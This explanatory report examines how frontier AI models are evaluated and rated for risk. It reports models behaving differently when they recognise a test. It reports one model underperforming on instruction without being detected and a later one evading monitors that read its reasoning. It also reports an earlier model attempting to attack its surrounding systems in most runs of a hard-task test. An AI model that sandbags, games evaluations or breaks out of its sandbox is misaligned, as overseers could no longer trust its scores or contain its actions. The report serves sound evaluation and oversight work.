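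At that level, 20 comparisons (a hypothetical number) would produce about two "significant" differences on average by chance if nothing had changed. OpenAI reported two, which may still be real. The best check is to repeat those comparisons with new data.

Marking introduces other errors, especially when a model writes its own answers. HealthBench gives points for covering items on a marking scheme, so longer answers have more chances to earn points. GPT-5.5 had a higher raw score than GPT-6 Astra on the main HealthBench test, 58.4 compared with 56.9. But GPT-5.5's answers averaged 2,313 characters and Astra's averaged 1,760. OpenAI subtracts 2.99 points for every 500 characters above 2,000, and adds points at the same rate for shorter answers:

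GPT-5.5: 58.4 − 2.99 × (2,313 − 2,000)/500 ≈ 56.5

GPT-6 Astra: 56.9 + 2.99 × (2,000 − 1,760)/500 ≈ 58.3

The correction reverses the order of the two models. It may not be exact, because some long answers are better and deserve the extra points. Automated graders can also score answers too low, for example by rejecting a correct answer in an unusual format. The best check is to have experts mark a sample of the same answers without knowing which model wrote them or what score the grader gave.

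Mistakes in the set-up can also change a score. On 22 September OpenAI corrected Astra's HealthBench results because it had configured the tests wrongly. *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra’s evaluation metrics* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI had also changed several benchmark figures after announcing the model on 3 September. In some cases Astra's results improved while those of Anthropic's models got worse. To compare scores, readers need to know the date, model version and settings.

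### Models that recognise a test

Leading models often recognise that they are being tested. Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, tested GPT-6 Astra for deception and sabotage. The model's written reasoning mentioned the possibility of a test in 41.1% of samples, compared with 27.7% for GPT-5.5 at the same reasoning effort. At maximum effort, Astra's rate was 50.6%.

Rates were much lower in OpenAI's replays of ordinary coding tasks, at 9.6% for Astra and 2.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The rate was 0.76% in the original records, which came from several models. thezvi quotes OpenAI's statement that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of this awareness than GPT-6 Astra. These rates include only the awareness a model states in its reasoning, so they miss cases where it recognises a test without saying so.

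A model that recognises a test can still get an accurate score. It might try harder, as people usually do in exams, but in a test of dangerous abilities it might become more cautious and do worse. In a test of behaviour, it might behave well only because it thinks someone is watching. Apollo therefore concluded that Astra's low rates of misbehaviour weren't substantial evidence about how the model would behave elsewhere.

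One check is to leave out the runs in which a model shows awareness of being tested. When OpenAI did this with its coding replays, Astra had 57% fewer serious flags for misbehaviour than Sol, compared with 53% fewer in the full set. The awareness that showed up in the runs therefore doesn't explain Astra's better behaviour, but awareness that the model didn't express still could.

In 2025, Anthropic tried a stronger check on Claude Sonnet 4.5. It weakened patterns inside the model that seemed to represent suspicion that it was being tested, then ran the test again. Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it’s being tested* reports that the model mentioned being in a test much less often and in some cases misbehaved more. It still behaved at least as well as earlier Claude models, so awareness of the test explained only part of its improvement. Evaluators could use the same method to find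 out whether this awareness lowers a model's score on a capability test.

### Deliberate underperformance

A model sandbags when it scores below its ability on a test, either because it was told to or as its own strategy. Researchers can tell a model to do badly and check whether their monitoring systems notice. OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* acknowledges that GPT-6 Astra was able to underperform on instruction without detection. According to OpenAI's statement in thezvi, GPT-6.2 Astra is in some tests even better at evading monitors that read its reasoning.

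These results make it harder to trust a low score just because the monitors found nothing suspicious. Watching only the model's actions doesn't solve this problem, because a deliberate mistake can look exactly like an accidental one. The results don't show that either model has ever underperformed on its own initiative.

The best available check is to train the model on correct answers to similar questions. If a small amount of training raises the score sharply, the model probably had the ability already. Evaluators should give an older model the same training for comparison, since some tasks are easy to learn. Barnett and Thiergart note that this method works only when people can supply good examples. It couldn't reveal an ability beyond what people can do, or a type of attack nobody has thought of.

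### Did GPT-6.2 Astra hold back on biology tests?

OpenAI's biology tests showed little progress from GPT-6 Astra to GPT-6.2 Astra, while Sequitur Research found large improvements in simulated laboratory work. Mowshowitz's best explanation, in thezvi, is that the model noticed the tests and was less inclined to do well, which he calls "effectively sandbagging whether or not that was a conscious choice". He sees possible signs of this in SecureBio's results and some of UK AISI's work, but says his concern comes more from a general worry about sandbagging than from these scores.

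Some evidence fits his suspicion. GPT-6.2 Astra showed more awareness of being tested than its predecessor. It also did well on science tests that don't look like tests of dangerous abilities. OpenAI reports that it set a record on the Vals Science Index, which includes interpreting real biological data, and Sequitur's simulation used harmless organisms. A model that held back only on hazardous subjects could produce this pattern.

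But there are several innocent explanations:

- Fewer refusals could have lowered the adjusted scores, as probably happened with GPT-Rosalind-6.
- Some of the tests may be saturated.
- OpenAI says GPT-6.2 Astra gets better results on demanding tasks with fewer output tokens. Shorter reasoning might still cost it a few points on difficult biology questions.
- The new model may have improved mainly at long tasks, which Sequitur's simulation measures and short questions don't.

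GPT-6.2 Astra's cyber results are also evidence against the model generally hiding dangerous abilities. It took over UK AISI's hardest network in every run, even though this was plainly a hacking test. It could still have deliberately underperformed on biology alone, but that would require an explanation of why it treated the two subjects so differently. Mowshowitz notes that Irregular's cyber tests showed no improvement over GPT-6 Astra, but tests that measure different skills would also be expected to show a mix of gains and flat results.

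The innocent explanations seem more likely, because each is a known reason for scores to stay flat or fall, and nobody has shown that the model underperformed deliberately. A few experiments could provide much better evidence.

| Experiment | Result if the model held back | Result if it did not |
|---|---|---|
| Test the same skill on harmless and hazardous subjects | worse than GPT-6 Astra only on hazardous subjects | similar change on both |
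| Weaken the model's recognition of tests | scores rise mainly on hazardous subjects | little change, or a similar change on both |
| Train both Astra models briefly on similar questions | GPT-6.2 Astra gains much more | similar gains |
| Compare the two models' answers to each question | new mistakes on questions GPT-6 Astra found easy | new mistakes mostly on hard or ambiguous questions |

Refusals could distort all four experiments, so the evaluators would need versions of both models that refuse almost nothing. Comparing the answers would be easiest, because OpenAI presumably still has the records, and it would show directly how much of the change came from refusals. The training experiment would give stronger evidence of a hidden ability, but only OpenAI or an evaluator with similar access to the models could run it.

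## How do developers and outside evaluators turn results into a decision?

Developers compare test results with thresholds they wrote in advance, but hardly any of these thresholds are test scores. Most describe what a person could do with the model, or what the model could do alone, and the company's staff judge whether the evidence fits the description. Similar results can therefore lead to different ratings. OpenAI put GPT-6 Astra at its highest level for cyber attacks. Anthropic says Claude Mythos 5.2, which does almost as well on one of the same tests, is below the company's threshold for cyber attacks.

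### What the thresholds say

OpenAI has two levels, High and Critical, for each risk it tracks. A model rated High needs stronger safeguards before release, and one rated Critical also needs them during development. Anthropic has separate levels for each kind of risk, including CB-1 and CB-2 for chemical and biological weapons.

| Domain | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind (September 2025 wording) |
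|---|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | High: gives novices meaningful help to create known severe threats. Critical: helps an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or completes the whole engineering process without people. **GPT-6.2 Astra: High** | CB-1: significantly helps people with basic technical training to make known weapons. CB-2: significantly helps expert-backed teams to make new and far more destructive ones. **Mythos 5.2: CB-2 not reached** | Helps people with low to medium resources enough to cause additional severe harm |
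| Cyber attacks | Critical: finds and exploits zero-days of all severity levels in many hardened critical systems without people, or plans and carries out new kinds of attack on hardened targets from a general goal. **GPT-6.2 Astra: Critical** | Tier 2: runs whole operations alone, develops new offensive abilities and adapts to keep its access. **Mythos 5.2: not reached** | Helps with high-impact attacks enough to cause additional severe harm |
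| AI research | High: is as useful as giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career engineer as an assistant. **GPT-6.2 Astra: High** | AI doubles the pace of progress, or could replace the company's researchers. **Mythos 5.2: not reached, but Anthropic expects future models to reach it** | AI has made progress substantially faster than in the past, or could do all the work of any Google team that improves AI |

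GPT-6.2 Astra is the first released model that OpenAI has rated High for AI self-improvement. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Sol, released the same day, has the same ratings for biology and cyber attacks but is below High for self-improvement. The three companies also track different risks. Google DeepMind has a threshold for harmful manipulation, while OpenAI dropped its own and has none for nuclear weapons.

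With only two levels per risk, models can change a lot without their rating changing. OpenAI was already preparing in June 2025 for its models to reach High in biology, and GPT-6.2 Astra was rated High 17 months later. In cyber attacks, OpenAI's models have already reached the top level. Zvi Mowshowitz suggests in thezvi that a higher level may be needed, because the current scale couldn't show further progress.

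### Showing that a threshold is met, or failing to rule it out

A developer can conclude that a model meets a threshold, or that the developer can't rule this out. To conclude that the model meets it, the developer needs to see the model succeed on tasks close enough to the threshold's written description. Ruling a threshold out is harder, because a model that fails today might succeed with better tools or more time. A developer that can't rule a threshold out treats it as met and applies the safeguards.

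GPT-6 Astra's adjusted scores passed three of four biology tests, two of which may be saturated, so OpenAI called the model's High biology rating precautionary. It added that laboratory trials with people might later change the rating. In May 2025, Anthropic similarly released Claude Opus 4 with stronger protections because it couldn't rule out that the model would help novices make biological weapons.

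A simple calculation shows why it can make sense to act on a possibility. Let *p* be the chance that the model has the dangerous ability, *c* the cost of the safeguards, and *L* the expected harm that they would prevent if it does. The safeguards are worth having when

*p* × *L* > *c*, or *p* > *c*/*L*

If the harm would be 50 times as large as the cost of safeguards, a 2% chance of that harm is enough to justify them. Nobody can measure the probability of harm (*p*) or its size (*L*) well for these risks, but the calculation explains why a developer might apply safeguards to a model that probably doesn't need them.

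Developers can also avoid a lot of testing by comparing a new model with one they have already assessed. Anthropic relied partly on such a comparison in its July 2026 decision on Claude Opus 5. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for that model, it was not more capable overall than Claude Fable 5, which the company had already assessed. However, a model that is no better overall can still be better at one dangerous task.

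### How OpenAI decided on GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI used both kinds of reasoning about the same model within a month. *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on 7 August, announced that the company could not rule out Critical cyber ability in Astra, which was still in development. OpenAI had reached this conclusion the night before, based on a few days of internal tests and expert opinion.

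The company acted on the possibility at once. It moved Astra's tests to more isolated environments, strengthened the protection of the model's weights, and began monitoring every use of the model as an agent. It also paused internal work on Astra that didn't yet meet the new rules. Some training had already stopped for two weeks because of the Hugging Face break-in, and OpenAI held back one large training run until 28 August.

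On 1 September OpenAI announced that Astra did meet the threshold. It now cited Astra's results on recently disclosed browser flaws, the two zero-days the model found during that test, and successful attacks on a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. OpenAI began releasing the model two days later.

The Critical rating didn't prevent the release, because under OpenAI's framework, the decision depends on whether the safeguards reduce the risk enough. The company had to consider both criminals who might use Astra and attacks that Astra might start without being asked. On a set of prompts designed to get past its refusals, Astra refused 91.5% of requests for cyber attacks, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also built a test based on the Hugging Face incident. In the test, a model faced very hard tasks and could try to attack the surrounding systems instead. Sol tried this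 in 56% of runs and Astra in none.

These are good results, but the model still failed to refuse 8.5% of the hostile prompts. OpenAI relies on other safeguards to stop these, such as filters that check conversations and monitors that can halt a task. At first it gave only a small group of testers access to Astra's most advanced cyber abilities.

### Did Astra really defeat "many hardened" systems?

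The first part of OpenAI's threshold requires working exploits in "many" hardened critical systems, without human intervention. OpenAI has described successful attacks on two, the browser and the operating system. These show that Astra can do this, but not that it can do it to many systems.

The browser attack also involved a small amount of human help. OpenAI's experts noticed that Astra's first success was against a weakened version of the browser, so they gave it the new goal of attacking the official release. They did not give it any ideas.

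The outside results support the rating less strongly. Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, but still concluded that offensive use of Astra could pose a meaningful risk to real systems. Its results are compatible with OpenAI's, but neither set is enough to justify the word "many".

More evidence appeared after the decision. On 5 November OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber, which it also rated Critical. CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* reports that the model helped develop working exploits for 948 flaws in the core of the Linux operating system, 588 of them previously unknown. The model also found 81 serious flaws in the Firefox browser. These are large numbers, but they cover only two products, and OpenAI's researchers were working with the model.

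The second part of the threshold covers complete attacks on hardened targets. Astra succeeded in every completed run on UK AISI's Zero Energy network, which is evidence that it meets this part, despite the missing defenders and the router fault. However, AISI published this result three months after OpenAI's decision.

The rating therefore went somewhat beyond what the published results had proved in September. That seems reasonable for a safety decision, because waiting for proof on many critical systems would have meant attacking many more of them, and OpenAI could have been wrong in the meantime. But "Critical" is OpenAI's judgement of all the evidence, some of which it has kept secret.

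### Where expert judgement comes in

OpenAI turns scores into ratings using what it calls indicative thresholds. In biology, it can base these on human experts' scores for the High level but not for the Critical level, which concerns whether a model could help experts do something new. The thresholds below are therefore based partly on OpenAI's survey of outside specialists.

| What the model predicts | Indicative threshold | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
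|---|---|---|---|
| How small changes affect a human protein | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.40 |
| How well certain viruses enter animal cells | 0.75 | 0.43 | 0.45 |

The scores are on different scales, so they can't be compared. For Astra, the table gives the better result of the two versions that OpenAI tested. Both results are well below the line, so Astra would still have been below it if the specialists had set it somewhat lower. If a future model scores 0.58 on the first test, the decision will depend heavily on why the line is at 0.60.

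Even a good threshold wouldn't be enough to reach a decision. Someone would still have to decide whether predicting a protein's behaviour is one of the steps that currently stop an expert from creating a new threat. OpenAI held a two-day workshop with 25 specialists to help it identify such steps, which also included inventing an idea and running an automated laboratory. Someone would also have to decide what to do when tests disagree, because there is no published rule for whether, for example, a model needs two or three results out of four above the threshold to be rated High.

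Anthropic relies on judgement at least as much. To find out whether Mythos 5.2 had reached CB-2, it gave the model to scientists and had graders assess what they produced within 16 hours. In one scenario, about viruses that infect bacteria, 13 of 16 participants believed they couldn't have finished in time without the model, as did 14 of 16 in another scenario. The graders estimated that the work would take 15 working days to reproduce without the model, compared with 8.4 for work done with Claude Opus 5.5.

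But no report has scored more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model overestimated how original its ideas were. Anthropic concluded that it had not reached CB-2. Mowshowitz agrees in thezvi, but he objects that nobody outside the company knows what result would have changed the decision. He makes the same objection about cyber attacks. Mythos 5.2 solved 341 of the 869 ExploitGym challenges, or 39%, while GPT-6 Astra had solved 42.4%. Anthropic's Tier 2 requires a fully autonomous operation that adapts to stay hidden or keep its access, which ExploitGym doesn't test.

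Mowshowitz's objection is strong. If a company announced in advance which results would raise its rating, it could still decide not to raise it, but it would have to explain why. Otherwise, it can describe any improvement as moderate. But published criteria might also be wrong. OpenAI retired one biology test because its software revealed part of the answer, and a binding rule based on that test would have been worse than judgement.

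After the ratings, OpenAI's staff write an internal report on the safeguards, its Safety Advisory Group makes a recommendation, and the company's leaders decide. OpenAI publishes a summary of the report.

### Releasing one model in several forms

The decision is often about who gets which version of a model. Anthropic has released its leading models in two forms since at least Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes these two as configurations of the same model. Anyone can use Fable, but organisations have to apply for Mythos, which has fewer restrictions in biology and cybersecurity.

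When Fable 5.2 blocks a dangerous request, an older and less capable Claude model answers instead. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Fable 5.2 blocked about 55% fewer requests than Fable 5.1 in early testing. Anthropic says the safeguards are just as robust. Fewer blocks could mean that the filters have become more accurate or more permissive, so the 55% figure alone isn't enough to confirm Anthropic's claim.

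An approval system moves part of the risk from the filters to the approval process. Anyone who steals an approved account gets the less restricted model, so OpenAI lists stolen accounts as a threat.

### What outside evaluators see, and for how long

SecureBio's assessment of GPT-6.2 Astra is an unusually clear example of outside testing. SecureBio got access on 26 October 2026 and sent OpenAI its first findings four days later. It received updated versions on 6 November and delivered its final report on 13 November. OpenAI released the model on 17 November, and SecureBio published a summary and a full technical report on 2 December.

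OpenAI provided several versions of the same model. One had the usual safeguards. Another had its biology filters switched off, so only its training would make it refuse. A third had neither the filters nor the training to refuse.

The most important finding was that the version without filters refused only 2.1% of requests on SecureBio's DNA-screening test. Earlier OpenAI models had refused all of them in the same situation. Sometimes the model replaced the dangerous material with something harmless and continued to help, but its advice might also have worked for the dangerous material.

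SecureBio reported the problem, and OpenAI supplied a new version that refused every request on this test. Ordinary users wouldn't have received the help anyway, because the filters blocked all the requests in every version with full safeguards. The change still matters if someone gets past the filters, or if OpenAI switches them off for an approved customer.

This is good evidence that outside testing can improve a model before release, but weaker evidence that the underlying problem is gone. OpenAI knew which test had revealed the problem, and training a model to refuse one kind of request doesn't necessarily make it handle others more safely. SecureBio had seven days to examine the new versions.

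Short access limits other evaluators too. OpenAI acknowledges in GPT-6 Astra's system card that UK AISI could not finish testing how well people could monitor the model during long tasks. In AISI's long cyber simulations, up to 80% of the summaries of the model's reasoning were missing. AISI intends to use these summaries to monitor models during such tests.

Evaluators sometimes test a different version of a model from the one the public gets. METR tested an early version of Mythos 5.2 that was better at AI research than the released one. Such a result helps set a cautious upper estimate of the released model's capabilities, but it doesn't measure them exactly. UK AISI and another outside group, Frontier Design, also tested the model before release.

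AEF-1, a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum, is meant to make these arrangements more consistent by setting minimum conditions for an evaluator's independence, access and openness about its methods. SecureBio chose its own methods for GPT-6.2 Astra, although OpenAI suggested ways to get the best performance out of the model. In its full report, SecureBio checks its assessment against the standard. An evaluator that checks its own compliance may be biased, much like a developer that rates its own model, but readers can at least compare its claims with a common list.

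An outside group may also have little influence on the formal rating. The contents list of OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) separates the tests used to assess each biology level from "additional informational assessments". The section numbers Mowshowitz gives suggest that SecureBio's and Sequitur Research's work falls under the additional assessments. Sequitur found large improvements in simulated laboratory work, and the rating stayed at High.

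### What the law requires

Since August 2025, the European Union's AI Act has required developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them. Developers must try to provoke dangerous behaviour, document the results, and assess and reduce severe risks. A code of practice, which companies can sign to show that they comply with the Act, also calls for independent evaluators in many cases but allows exceptions, for example when a model is similar to one already shown to be safe enough.

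California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. When they release a new frontier model, they must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk, give the results, and describe how much outside evaluators were involved. A developer that used no outside evaluators can comply by reporting that. Under the law, a risk is catastrophic if one incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage.

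Neither law requires an outside auditor to confirm a rating. OpenAI could get into trouble for failing to test GPT-6.2 Astra or for ignoring its own framework, but it still decides for itself that the model is High rather than Critical in biology. UK AISI also depends on developers' cooperation to get access to models before release.

### Can developers judge themselves fairly?

Critics point out that the same company writes the threshold, can change it, runs most of the tests, interprets the results, and earns money from the release. In 2023 Anthropic promised to define its fourth safety level, including the warning signs that would trigger it, before it had a model at the third level. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reported in May 2025 that the company had released Claude Opus 4 with third-level protections without having defined those warning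 signs in detail.

Anthropic replied that the 2023 policy was outdated and that an October 2024 revision had changed how the levels worked. It also pointed out that the current policy contained thresholds for the fourth level, and that it had published a marked-up copy showing the changes. The reply is partly fair, since a policy written in 2023 was bound to need revision. But the company alone decided that it no longer had to keep the promise, at about the time keeping it would have become inconvenient.

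The best argument for letting developers assess their own models is that they sometimes make decisions that cost them money. OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development and release and gave the model its highest rating, although the outside evidence would have allowed it to argue for a lower one. This shows that self-assessment can work, though a delay of a few weeks is a much easier test than giving up a release. Developers also have internal records and computing power that outsiders lack.

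Anthropic's decision that Mythos 5.2 was below the threshold for AI research is harder to defend. In thezvi, Mowshowitz cites an estimate of 1.88 times, with an interval from 1.62 to 2.28. Repeating the calculation 100 times gave 32 results of 2 or higher. Under the cautious rule it used for Claude Opus 4, Anthropic would have had to treat the threshold as met.

The day after the release, Anthropic updated its S-1, the document that companies file in the United States before they sell shares to the public. The update said that Anthropic had met the threshold, because the policy applies when the company observes "or expects" such an acceleration, and it now expected one from future models. This doesn't strictly contradict the system card, which covered only what Mythos 5.2 had done. But someone who read only the system card would have misunderstood the company's position.

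Outsiders could challenge the decision because METR had published its study of the company a few days earlier. No outside group has published a comparable estimate for OpenAI.
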